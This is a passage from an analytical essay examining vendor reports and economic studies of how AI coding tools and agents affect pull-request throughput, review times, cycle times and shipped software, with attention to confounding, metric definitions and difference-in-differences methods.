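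In February 2026, Jellyfish reported about twice the throughput in the group with the highest AI adoption as in the lowest. Briefly's *'A rocket ship.' AI is doubling software output* gives the figures as 2.2 pull requests per engineer per week where at least 75% of engineers were frequent users, and 1.12 at low-adoption companies. The gap was 99% in Jellyfish's April edition and 67% in its July edition. The August edition also compares developers by their use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Developers who use more tokens merge more pull requests, but the increase levels off among the heaviest users.

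The gap could have narrowed by July without AI becoming less useful. Companies change groups as adoption spreads, and those still in the lowest group may differ from the ones there in February. Jellyfish's *The AI Divide Is Growing* suggests another possible reason: as output rises, reviews, testing and coordination start to limit what teams can finish.

The definition of a frequent user could create part of the gap. Someone who codes only two days a week can't use a coding tool on three, even if they use AI whenever they code. For example, suppose everyone at two companies uses AI whenever they code and merges 0.4 pull requests per coding day. At the first company, everyone codes five days a week. At the second, half the engineers code five days and the other half, perhaps team leads with many meetings, code two. The first company has 100% frequent users and merges 2.0 pull requests per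 engineer each week, while the second has 50% and merges 1.4. The first therefore merges 43% more per engineer, even though the two companies use AI in the same way. The 2025 adoption rate avoids this problem because it counts only coding days, so both companies would score 100%.

The August edition reports that the median company merges 0.7% of its pull requests with comments or formal reviews from AI tools but none from a person, and that the leading companies merge at least 3.5% that way. This category is smaller than merges without human review, since Jellyfish's definition doesn't seem to include pull requests with no review activity at all. At the company He and colleagues studied, 32% of pull requests had no human review after volume grew.

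Jellyfish lists delayed reviews among the bottlenecks that managers should look for, but its August edition has no series on review time, so readers can't use it to check whether reviews are slower at high-adoption companies. Jellyfish warns that these comparisons are correlational but doesn't include that warning in its 2025 forecast for the average company.

### Company size, industry and code layout

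Small companies merge more pull requests per developer than large ones, so company size could explain some of the gap if small companies also adopt AI faster. LinearB's *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) shows how large the difference is. The table lists how many merges per developer per week an organization needs to reach each band.

| Band | Start-up (up to 200 employees) | Scale-up (200–1,000) | Enterprise (over 1,000) |
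|---|---|---|---|
| Elite (top 10%) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Good (top 30%) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Fair (top 60%) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The start-up threshold is 56% to 60% higher than the enterprise threshold in every band. If all of Jellyfish's high adopters were start-ups and all its low adopters were enterprises, company size alone could produce a gap of nearly 60%, close to the 67% in the July edition. Real groups are more mixed. If start-ups made up 70% of the high adopters and 30% of the low adopters, and enterprises made up the rest, elite-level merge rates would average 1.96 for high adopters and 1.64 for low adopters, a gap of 20%.

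Company size and AI adoption may be related. In McKinsey's *Measuring AI in software development*, Jellyfish's chief executive, Andrew Lau, describes redesigning roles, processes and incentives as the hardest phase of adopting AI, and says that older, larger companies face friction here that newer ones don't. But LinearB collected its benchmarks when AI use was already widespread, so the gap it found between companies of different sizes may partly reflect the effect of AI. Adjusting for size could then remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

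Company size explains the shorter cycle times less well. In LinearB's data, the "good" band ends at 71 hours for start-ups and 89 for enterprises, but the "fair" band ends at almost the same point for both, at 164 and 165 hours. LinearB's cycle time also includes deployment, which Jellyfish leaves out.

Throughput also differs by industry. In the third quarter of 2025, before the sharpest rise in AI use in DX's data, technology companies in that data had a median of 1.5 pull requests per engineer per week, 55% more than the 0.97 in traditional industries such as retail and manufacturing.

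Arcolano's talk shows that the layout of a company's code matters too. Jellyfish grouped companies by how many repositories a typical engineer changes in a week. Going from zero to full AI adoption corresponded to roughly four times the throughput in the two groups with the fewest repositories per engineer and twice the throughput in the next group. In the group with the most, there was essentially no correlation, and the trend was slightly negative. Arcolano thinks AI tools are less effective there because they work best with one repository at a time and much of the knowledge of how the repositories fit together is only in senior engineers' heads.

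Companies with many repositories also merge more pull requests at any level of AI use, since a single feature may need a separate change in each repository. Arcolano therefore advises managers to track changes in their own team's throughput rather than rely on absolute counts. This is good advice, but Jellyfish's chart compares absolute counts across companies. Confounding can make the association look stronger or weaker than it is. The fourfold trends are steeper than the overall one, so pooling all companies may hide a stronger association in some of them.

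### DX's figures on volume and size

DX mostly follows its customers over time. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, a July 2026 DX report on more than 500 organizations, reports that median weekly throughput rose 37% over four quarters, from 1.42 to 1.94 pull requests per engineer. DX calls this measure TrueThroughput. It weights each pull request by the complexity of its changes and is usually lower than a simple count. By the second quarter of 2026, it had reached about 2.2 in organizations with 15 to 99 engineers, compared with 1.2 in those with 750 or more.

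The 37% figure has no comparison group, so it shares the main weakness of Faros's before-and-after figures. DX used to compare AI users with non-users, but more than 90% of developers now use AI, and Reock writes that that comparison is no longer viable.

An earlier DX study, *AI and Engineering Velocity*, found much less growth. It followed more than 400 companies from November 2024 to February 2026. AI use rose by an average of 65%, but median throughput rose by only 7.76%. *AI's impact on engineering velocity is more modest than expected*, also from DX, reports a mean increase of 13.1%, which a few outliers pulled up. Both results can be right, because most of the 37% rise came in the first half of 2026 and the earlier study ended in February. The samples also differ, and a median can change when the data includes different companies.

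In DX's 2025 data, the gap between AI users and non-users was much larger than the growth in throughput over time. DX's *AI-assisted engineering*, which covers more than 51,000 developers, reports that people who used AI every day merged a median of 2.3 pull requests a week, 60% more than non-users. If AI caused that whole difference, a 65% increase in AI use should have raised throughput by more than 8%. This is a rough test, because a 65% increase is a smaller step than going from no use to daily use. But the gap may also arise because the most active developers are more likely to use AI every day.

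Pull requests have also grown larger. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports that median size rose from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, based on telemetry from more than 400 companies. That is a 64% increase, well short of the near doubling in the title. Houck's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that the average rose from 42 lines to 72, probably based on the same data. DX's estimate of how much code AI writes relies on developers' own reports rather than telemetry.

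If a typical engineer merged 37% more pull requests and each was 64% larger, colleagues would have about 2.2 times as many changed lines to review. This figure is approximate, because medians don't multiply exactly and TrueThroughput may already give larger changes more weight. Houck draws the same general conclusion from the two trends and expects review to break down unless reviewers' capacity grows.

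DX's July report shows that developers' ratings of review turnaround got worse over the year, but it doesn't give review times in hours, so the decline could reflect less patience rather than longer waits. Rafe Colburn of Etsy, whom Reock quotes, suggests that a delay that was tolerable when a change took two days to write feels unbearable when the change takes ten minutes.

### How cycle time can fall while reviews get slower

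Jellyfish reports falling cycle times and Faros reports rising review times, but they make different comparisons. In the next example, which is invented, cycle time rises at each of two companies as it adopts more AI.

| | AI adoption | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, first year | 10% | 20 hours |
| Bank, second year | 30% | 22 hours |
| Start-up, first year | 60% | 10 hours |
| Start-up, second year | 80% | 12 hours |

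A line through all four points falls from about 23 hours at zero adoption to 7 at full adoption. Jellyfish would plot a steep improvement, but Faros compares teams with their own past and would find that both companies had slowed down. The line falls because the start-up was faster to begin with and uses more AI.

Both results could also hold within one company, because cycle time includes coding as well as review. Suppose a change used to take 10 hours to code and 6.7 hours to review, and now takes 4 and 8.7. Cycle time has fallen from 16.7 hours to 12.7, although review takes 30% longer. With the same drop in coding time, cycle time would still fall if review time rose by 91%, as long as review originally took less than about 6.6 hours.

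AI may shorten measured coding time by more than it shortens the actual work. Jellyfish measures coding time from the first commit, so a developer who works with an AI tool for an afternoon and commits only the finished result will have a coding time of minutes, while someone who commits the first few lines at lunchtime will have a coding time of several hours.

An older Jellyfish analysis, *AI Use in Engineering Up 260% YoY* (2025), does report review time and found that reviews were faster with AI. It covers 2.2 million merged pull requests from 259 companies that used Copilot, and compares pull-request authors who used AI at least three times a week with those who didn't use it. In the second quarter of 2025, the frequent users' pull requests averaged 8.6 hours less coding time and 5.1 hours less review time, a total saving of 13.7 hours. However, Jellyfish gives the average cycle times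 as 95.5 and 83.8 hours, which differ by only 11.7 hours. Its stated speedup of 1.16 times is closer to what a 13.7-hour saving would give, so 83.8 may be a misprint for 81.8.

The definition of review time is a bigger problem. Jellyfish measures it from the last commit to the merge, so the count restarts whenever a reviewer's request leads to a new commit. In the earlier example of a pull request whose author took 27 hours to respond to a comment, the last commit came on Wednesday at 14:00 and the merge at 16:00. LinearB would record 29 hours of review, while Jellyfish would record 2 hours of review and 52 of coding. If AI-written changes needed more rounds of correction, Jellyfish's review time might not rise at all.

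Among Jellyfish's own engineers, those who used Bugbot, an AI reviewer, merged more pull requests but had longer cycle times. According to the company's account of introducing the tool, 18 users merged 38.2 pull requests each over 53 days in early 2026, compared with 18.4 for 54 non-users. The users' median cycle time was 17.8 hours, compared with 5.5 for non-users, even though their pull requests were 82% smaller. Jellyfish attributes the delay to competition for human reviewers, as queueing theory would suggest. But if everyone shared the same reviewers, the non-users' pull requests should also have waited longer, so this explanation works only if the two groups mostly have separate reviewers.

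This case also shows that a count of pull requests may mean little. Multiplying the counts by average size gives about 10,000 changed lines per Bugbot user and 27,000 per non-user. However, Jellyfish reports the same two average sizes, 1,481 and 268 lines, for both the users' own change in 2025 and the comparison with colleagues in 2026, so one pair is probably an error.

Jellyfish has recently moved closer to Faros's position. Its *State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026) is based on 670 companies, and on the download page Jellyfish promises to explain why faster coding "is not translating into faster delivery".

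### What counts as an agent's pull request

Jellyfish puts agents' share of pull requests at 48% among top adopters, whereas Faros has put it at under 1%. Jellyfish's own figures have spanned nearly that entire range in about a year, partly because they describe different groups of companies, and its definition has also changed.

| Jellyfish figure | What makes it an agent's pull request | Share |
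|---|---|---|
| 2025 | An agent opened or merged it, or wrote any of its commits | Under 0.2% of all pull requests |
| February 2026 | An agent opened it or made any of its commits | 8% at top adopters |
| April 2026 | An agent opened it | 35% at top adopters |
| July 2026 | An agent opened it | 48% at top adopters |
| August 2026 | An agent opened it or made any of its commits | 48% at top adopters |

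The 2025 figure comes from Jellyfish's *How Prevalent Is Autonomous Agent Use*, which found signs of agents in only about 8,000 pull requests over three months. If a developer writes a change and an agent adds one commit to fix a failing test, the pull request counts as the agent's under the February and August definitions but not under the April and July ones. The share rose from 8% to 35% even though the definition narrowed, so the change in wording can't explain the rise. From July to August the definition widened again, but the share stayed at 48%. Either few pull requests meet the wider definition but not the narrower one, or Jellyfish changed the description without changing the calculation.

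"Top adopters" appears to mean companies at the 90th percentile. Platform Engineering's *AI benchmarks* (2026), a summary of a talk by Arcolano, puts the share early in the year at about 10% for that percentile and 1% for the median company. By the end of February, Jellyfish reported 14.5% at the 90th percentile and around 2% at the median. The 48% therefore describes unusually heavy users, and the share of all pull requests could be far lower.

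If Faros's figure covers the full two years of data in its 2026 report, most of that data comes from before the growth that Jellyfish found. Differences in dates and percentiles could then explain most of the gap between the two companies' figures.

An organization ranked in LinearB's top 10% between February and May 2026 if at least 4.7% of its pull requests were agentic, while Jellyfish reported 35% for its top adopters in April. The companies' definitions don't account for this gap. LinearB counts a pull request as agentic when an agent generates the code, commits it and opens the pull request. This is stricter than Jellyfish's April rule, but the difference has little effect because an agent that opens a pull request has usually written the code too. The gap probably exists because the companies have different customers or because one recognizes many more agent accounts than the other.

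## Economists' studies of company and platform records

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), uses Jellyfish's records and finds that reviews became slower after companies adopted AI tools. Chen and Stratton followed hundreds of companies before and after adoption and compared them with companies that adopted later or not at all. None of the vendors' headline figures makes this kind of comparison. Jellyfish's own analysis, which compares companies with one another, links heavier AI use to shorter cycle times. Chen and Stratton's paper is still under revision, and its estimate of how much more work companies finish changed considerably between August and November 2026.

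### Early adopters and late adopters

The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in adopters with the change over the same period in those that have not yet adopted. In this invented example, two firms start using AI agents six months apart.

| Average review time, in hours | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, adopts in July 2025 | 10 | 18 | 24 |
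| Firm B, adopts in January 2026 | 14 | 17 | 22 |

Between the first and second halves of 2025, firm A's review time rises by 8 hours. Firm B's rises by 3 hours even though B has no agents yet, perhaps because both firms have stopped hiring. The method subtracts B's rise from A's, which leaves 5 hours attributed to the agents, a 50% increase on A's starting level. A before-and-after comparison like Faros's would give an increase of 80%. A comparison between companies in late 2025, like Jellyfish's, would show reviews taking only 6% longer at A than at B, because B's reviews were already slower before A adopted agents.

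Economists call the design "staggered" when firms adopt at many dates, and the calculation then becomes a regression over all the firms. In an earlier analysis for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton included a control for each worker and one for each month. The worker controls remove lasting differences between people, and the month controls remove changes that affect everyone, such as the December holidays.

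This kind of regression can give misleading results if it compares new adopters with firms that have already adopted. Suppose firm A already uses agents when firm B adopts them in January 2026. B's review time rises by 5 hours, while A's rises by 6 hours over the same months as its developers give more work to agents. If A is the comparison, B's agents appear to have made reviews an hour faster, although reviews slowed at both firms. Newer versions of the method avoid this problem by comparing adopters only with firms that haven't adopted yet.

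Even then, the method assumes that without AI, adopters would have changed as later adopters did. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by noting that a company that wants an AI tool usually has to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small pilot. The time this takes varies a lot, for reasons plausibly unrelated to how fast the company is growing. B is a fair comparison if A adopted first because its lawyers were quicker. But if A was rushing to finish a big release it had promised customers by the autumn, the deadline could have lengthened its reviews even without AI. An analyst can check whether the two firms' review times moved together before July 2025, but can't observe how A would have developed without agents.

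As in Faros's data, non-adopters are also running out, so estimates for the latest months depend on a shrinking group of holdouts.

Chen and Stratton measure adoption by firm rather than by developer. If half of a firm's developers use agents and each of them writes 60% more code, the firm's code output rises by only 30%. Chen and Stratton think this is probably why the coding gains they found are at the low end of recent estimates.

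### The August version and the November revision

The paper's first version dates from January 2026. Jellyfish said a preliminary version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. It found faster coding and no apparent harm to code quality, but no significant increase in features shipped.

By August the data had grown to about 700,000 workers, covered January 2021 to March 2026, and combined coding activity with tickets, calendars, HR records and AI usage. This version separates AI assistants from AI agents. After firms adopted assistants, lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the effect on commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects, raising lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all statistically significant.

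The August review results in the table come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article that is labeled "AI-generated" but quotes the paper. The figures for the 14 November revision come from Woodruff's blog post *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same sample of 720,542 developers at 655 firms for that revision.

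| After adoption of AI agents | August version | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Work events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira issues | Small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

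The last row matters most for the claim that companies write more code without finishing more work. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12% of the baseline mean, but their November estimate is above that limit. The two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because both have margins of error, and the revision uses a different set of firms and five more months of data, during which agents improved. Citations of the paper for "no more finished work" rely on the August version. On the November figures, resolved issues grew about 38% as much as pull requests did. The estimate for resolved issues is only borderline significant, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

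Woodruff also reports that pull requests wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer and that active review then takes 58.5% longer. If the time to approval were the sum of these two parts, it would have risen by between 58.5% and 59.9%, rather than the 56.1% in the table. The three estimates probably cover somewhat different sets of pull requests.

"Active review" is almost certainly elapsed time as well. With 35.7% more pull requests and 58.5% more effort on each, reviewers would be doing 115% more work, but the paper reports a 43.4% increase in review labor. The 58.5% therefore probably includes nights, meetings and time the pull request's author spent on revisions.

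### Does slower review explain the missing output?

Chen and Stratton count a Jira issue as resolved once its code is running in production. They also counted epics and found no significant increase in August either. If AI led teams to take on bigger issues, the count could stay flat even as output grew. To check this, they used a machine-learning model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and found no change in the average. The predictions could still miss extra work that nobody wrote into the ticket, such as better tests.

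Fewer engineers could in principle have produced the same output, a productivity gain that the issue count wouldn't show. The August version found no significant effect on employment. It rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment. For engineering employment it rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a 10% cut in engineers would be compatible with the data.

Longer reviews alone can't explain flat output. Suppose a team opens 100 pull requests a week and approval starts to take three days instead of two. The team finishes fewer pull requests during the change, but then returns to 100 a week, each finished a day later than before. Review holds back output only if the delayed pull requests pile up or get abandoned, or if people spend time on review and repairs that they would have spent on new features.

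The figures on change requests suggest that rework takes up some of the gain. According to Pipeline Mag, the share of pull requests in which a reviewer asked for changes rose by 12 percentage points, from 13% to about 25%. For every 100 pull requests before adoption, there were 123 afterwards. About 92 of those 123 went through without requested changes, compared with 87 of the original 100. That is an increase of only about 6%, while the total rose by 23%. This is rough arithmetic on averages, and a pull request sent back for changes may still ship the same day.

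Another possible explanation is that some of the extra code never belonged to a ticket. If developers use agents to build internal dashboards or tidy old modules that nobody had planned to touch, pull requests will rise without any increase in resolved issues, however fast the reviewers are.

### More drafts or weaker drafts?

Chen and Stratton built a model of software production in which AI changes both how many drafts developers produce and how good the drafts are. Either change can create a review bottleneck. More drafts mean more pull requests for each reviewer, and a firm can respond by assigning more people to review. Lower-quality drafts each need more work before anyone can approve them, and relief "would require improvements in the technology itself", as quoted in Pipeline Mag. Pipeline Mag also notes that the paper doesn't measure how much each cause contributes.

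Review time alone can't show whether reviews slowed because there were more pull requests or because each one took more effort to review. In the August data, the share of workers who do reviews rose by 14%, so pull requests per reviewer rose by only about 8% if employment stayed flat. In the simple queueing model from earlier, either cause is enough to explain the 49% increase in review time for a team that already uses 80% of its review capacity. Its average time would rise by about half with 8% more pull requests, or with the same number of pull requests and 7% more effort per review.

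Evidence on draft quality therefore has to come from how reviewers respond to the drafts. Larger pull requests would attract more comments and requests from reviewers, but the August version found no significant change in size. Consistent with this, lines of code grew only about 6% more than pull requests in both versions. Faros and DX report much larger increases in size over time. Part of those increases may come from a general trend that also affected firms without agents. A comparison group would remove the effect of such a trend.

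The rise in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI reviewers write many of them. By March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms had used AI review tools. The tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests but wrote 23.3% of review comments. If people wrote as many comments as before, the AI comments would raise the total by 30% (1 ÷ 0.767 = 1.30), most of the 35% increase. AI comments would explain less of the increase if firms in the comparison group also started using AI reviewers, because the method subtracts any increase both groups share.

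AI reviewers can't explain the rise in change requests in the same way. Even if they had requested changes on every pull request they touched, and nobody would otherwise have done so, the share of pull requests with change requests would have risen by 10.8 percentage points, less than the 12-point rise in the August version. The near doubling of change requests, with pull request size held constant, is the best evidence in either version that agents' drafts need more repair.

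Other studies only partly support this explanation. He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests had longer reviews but no more rounds of revision. They compared pull requests within the same month, which excludes the effect of any company-wide change, such as stricter standards for all code. Chen and Stratton's comparison between firms includes such changes if they followed adoption. Firms may have become stricter about everyone's pull requests, or He and colleagues' company may be different, since many of its reviewers approved without comment.

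*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human ones in popular public repositories. The agents' pull requests contained security smells, meaning patterns that often indicate a vulnerability, no more often than human ones, and needed no more follow-up work per line. This may be because the agents write cautious, template-like code or because people give them small, well-specified tasks. The differences between agents were larger than the difference between agents and people. Compared with human code, the odds that a project later reverted the code were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. A firm-level average across all AI agents would not show such a difference.

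However, follow-up work on merged code and the bug reports in the November revision are both poor measures of draft quality, because reviewers have already rejected or repaired the worst drafts. Woodruff reports that bugs per developer didn't change significantly after adoption, though the estimate was slightly negative. With 35.7% more pull requests, an unchanged bug count would mean about 26% fewer bugs per pull request. This could happen because the drafts were good or because careful reviewers sent weak ones back.

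Faros reported a 54% rise in bugs per developer, so the two sources' findings differ sharply. Faros had no comparison group, and its customers may differ from Jellyfish's. Neither source shows whether serious failures became more common, because a Jira bug report can describe anything from a misaligned button to a lost payment. Woodruff points out that the Harvard paper has no data on production incidents.

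### Stricter approval rules

Companies may have started to review the same code more strictly. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company had begun requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Only one senior engineer on the project could approve changes and, according to Pipeline Mag, looked at the junior's work about once a week. If pull requests arrive evenly through the week, they wait half a week on average, even if the code needs no changes.

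How to interpret the effect of a stricter approval rule depends on why the company introduced it. If the company tightened approval because agents had caused outages, the longer waits are a real consequence of adopting agents and belong in a firm-level estimate, though they are not evidence that the typical draft got worse. But if a new head of security bought the agents and tightened approval in the same month for unrelated reasons, the estimated effect of AI would include a delay that would have happened anyway.

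Timing could help distinguish these cases. Weaker drafts should lead to more change requests as soon as developers start using agents, while a rule introduced after an outage should produce a jump some months later. Pull requests that people wrote without AI would also help, because a rule for AI-generated code shouldn't increase change requests on them. The evidence for the rule is thin, because Woodruff counts it as a single anecdote among 21 interviews.

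In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) compared 669 developers in 103 public repositories, before and after agents arrived, with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. Without the comparison group, the results would have suggested that agents make reviewers careless. The one large effect that remained after the comparison was on pull-request descriptions, which became 76.8% longer.

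Awan's trend is the opposite of the one at Jellyfish's client firms, where reviews got slower. A company can require a particular senior engineer to approve a change, whereas many public projects let contributors merge their own work. This difference could explain why the same tools are associated with looser review in public projects and slower review at companies, though neither study tests this explanation.

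### From writing code to reviewing it

According to Woodruff, the November revision estimates that after firms adopted agents, coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%. If a typical engineer at these firms spent 11% of a 40-hour week on coding and 5% on review, as in the *Time Warp* survey, that would be about an hour less coding and 50 minutes more review a week.

Woodruff had written earlier the same week that most teams rubber-stamp large amounts of AI code, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He concluded that the typical firm "responds by reading harder", which slightly overstates the findings. Review labor grew by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, so labor per pull request grew by only about 6%. Most of the added labor went into handling more changes, but reviewers seem to have kept up their effort on each one, which is evidence against widespread rubber-stamping.

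Adding reviewers may also be harder than it sounds. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and gives 17.2% as the figure for reviewers chosen at random. The two numbers add up to 100%, so the second may just be the remaining share of reviews. If reviewers need to know the code, a company can't expand its review capacity simply by hiring, because new people take time to learn the system.

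The revision ends with a simulation of the next five years. If review stays at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year.

Amdahl's law explains why output levels off. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week, and each change takes 3 hours to code and 2 hours to review, so the team finishes 20 changes. Even if coding took no time and everyone moved to reviewing, the team could finish at most 50. If coding and review both became five times as fast, each change would take an hour and the team would finish 100.

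The lower forecast assumes that review won't get faster for five years. That seems pessimistic, since AI reviewers are already in use, and better drafts would speed up review even without better reviewers. The higher forecast requires rapid progress in both coding and review, with no other step becoming the bottleneck. Someone still has to decide what to build, and customers have to want more than four times as much software. Both forecasts extrapolate from recent gains from coding tools, and the estimated gain in lines of code went from 30% to 44% between two versions of the same paper. The simulation is best understood as an illustration of how much depends on review.

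Woodruff worries that the higher number will put pressure on managers to make review look faster. A company can shorten the time to approval by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or by approving more of them automatically. The difference between the two may take months to show up in the product.

### From commits to releases on GitHub

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, follows individual developers instead of firms. It combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal usage records for more than 100,000 developers. The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer ("sync" agents), and agents that work on a task alone ("async" agents).

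The method is a matched event study, which tracks a developer's activity before and after their first use of a tool and compares it with that of a similar developer. If someone starts using an agent in the second week of March 2025, the comparison is a developer who was active in the second week of March 2024 and whose activity in the 12 weeks before that was similar to the adopter's in the 12 weeks before adoption. Using a comparison from a year earlier avoids the common problem that people who seem not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately.

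The drawback is that any other difference between 2024 and 2025 could be mistaken for an effect of AI. People also often adopt a new tool when they start a project, and would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues addressed both risks with placebo tests, in which they applied the same method to coding tools without AI. They also found that adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption, and that the effects grew around the release of major new models.

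The gains shrink from each stage of production to the next. The table shows the cumulative effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

| Measure | Activity after adoption, as a multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories touched | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Pipeline Mag reports larger effects for the same paper, 240% for commits and 80% for projects, based on more than 500,000 developers. The paper's May 2026 version reports 180% for commits and 50% for projects. Both report 30% for releases.

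Pull requests rose by 150% in this study, compared with 23% or 35.7% in Chen and Stratton's Harvard paper. Some difference is expected, because this study follows people who started using a tool, while Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm that adopted one. Developers on public projects can also take on as much extra work as they like, while a company's plans limit what its engineers work on.

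Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines AI-generated output from the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity) and start at 1, the output of a stage is

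output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Gains therefore shrink further at each stage where human effort doesn't grow.

A review bottleneck could explain why releases increase less than pull requests, but so could testing and release planning, which also come between the two. And because a release can contain any number of changes, some of the gap would appear even if all the extra code reached users. For example, a project that publishes a new version every month will have 12 releases a year whether its developers merge 50 pull requests a month or 500.

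Evidence from app stores avoids part of this problem. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown in the Apple and Google stores and among Chrome browser extensions, but has changed little on SourceForge, a site for downloading free software. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest number of users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell from their data whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to discover them.

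Demirer and colleagues also caution that their study leaves out most software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, the kind many customers of engineering analytics platforms produce. Musolff is a paid research consultant for Microsoft, according to the disclosure published with the paper. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, one of the tools in the study, though the finding that large coding gains lead to much smaller gains in releases does little to promote Copilot.

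## Studies inside single companies

An average over hundreds of firms, like Chen and Stratton's, does not show what each firm did when its review queue grew. Researchers with one company's full records can see who wrote each change, when that person started using AI, and when the company changed its review rules, but their results may not hold at other companies.

### Same author, same month

People who adopt AI early tend to differ from their colleagues. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were opening nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers before they started using the tools. In a comparison of AI users with non-users, like the one DX used to publish, that earlier difference would look like an effect of AI.

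Review times have the same problem. In this invented example, a senior engineer and a new hire each open ten pull requests in March.

| | AI-authored | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer | 8 pull requests, 6 hours of review each | 2 pull requests, 5 hours each |
| New hire | 2 pull requests, 24 hours each | 8 pull requests, 20 hours each |
| Pooled average | 9.6 hours | 17 hours |

For both people, AI-authored pull requests take 20% longer to review than their other pull requests. But when the two sets are averaged together, the AI-authored ones appear to get reviewed 44% faster, because the person whose code colleagues trust also uses AI more.

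To avoid this, He and colleagues used a regression with controls for each author, each month and the number of lines and files changed. The regression will still overstate how much AI speeds up review if a new hire's pull requests get reviewed faster as colleagues come to trust that person, and the new hire starts using AI over the same months.

Researchers who study a single company can also find out when its rules changed. He et al. knew the month management set its target, the month each developer first used an AI tool, and roughly when the company began approving some changes automatically. A vendor that pools data from a thousand customers will rarely know these dates for any of them.

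Comparing AI-written and handwritten changes from the same month misses any delay that affects both. If AI-written changes fill the review queue, handwritten changes wait longer too, so the difference between the two may be much smaller than AI's total effect on review time.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The company sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. It paid for AI coding tools without limiting licenses or usage.

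He and colleagues obtained one company's GitHub history and its usage logs for two AI tools, Cursor and Claude Code. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company also labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, though the researchers couldn't observe how it decides. The share of pull requests with this label rose from almost zero to about 90%.

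The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The metric in the email, which counts merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

It is less clear how much of this came from AI. He and colleagues compared 451 developers before and after they adopted AI, and used 113 who never did to track how output was changing without adoption. Output rose by about 12% when someone first used a tool and kept growing with use. By April 2026 it had reached 1.46 times the earlier level, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimated that AI had multiplied output by between about 1.5, if none of the shared growth came from AI, and 2.09, if all of it did.

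Even the lower figure depends on the method. Two estimators that compare adopters only with developers who haven't yet adopted gave average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. Few such developers were left by early 2026, and a third of the "never-adopters" had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. Both problems could hide part of a real effect.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

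He et al. regard the company as close to a best case and treat its gains as an upper bound. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. These results don't support expecting output to double at a bank with thirty-year-old code.

### About three commented reviews a month

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the final figures describe the same month, at least 52% of pull requests got both kinds of review, at least 16% got only an automated review, and at most 16% got neither. After controlling for author, month and size, AI-authored pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review, so human review also declined for handwritten code.

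The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, but total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so the number with a human comment rose by about two thirds. The number of reviewers rose by half, so each commented on only slightly more pull requests than before, on average. This fits the reported median of about three commented reviews per reviewer per month throughout. Approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer.

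He and colleagues conclude that the load per reviewer doubled. They divided all pull requests, including the third that no person reviewed, by the number of reviewers. The number of human-reviewed pull requests per reviewer rose by closer to 60%.

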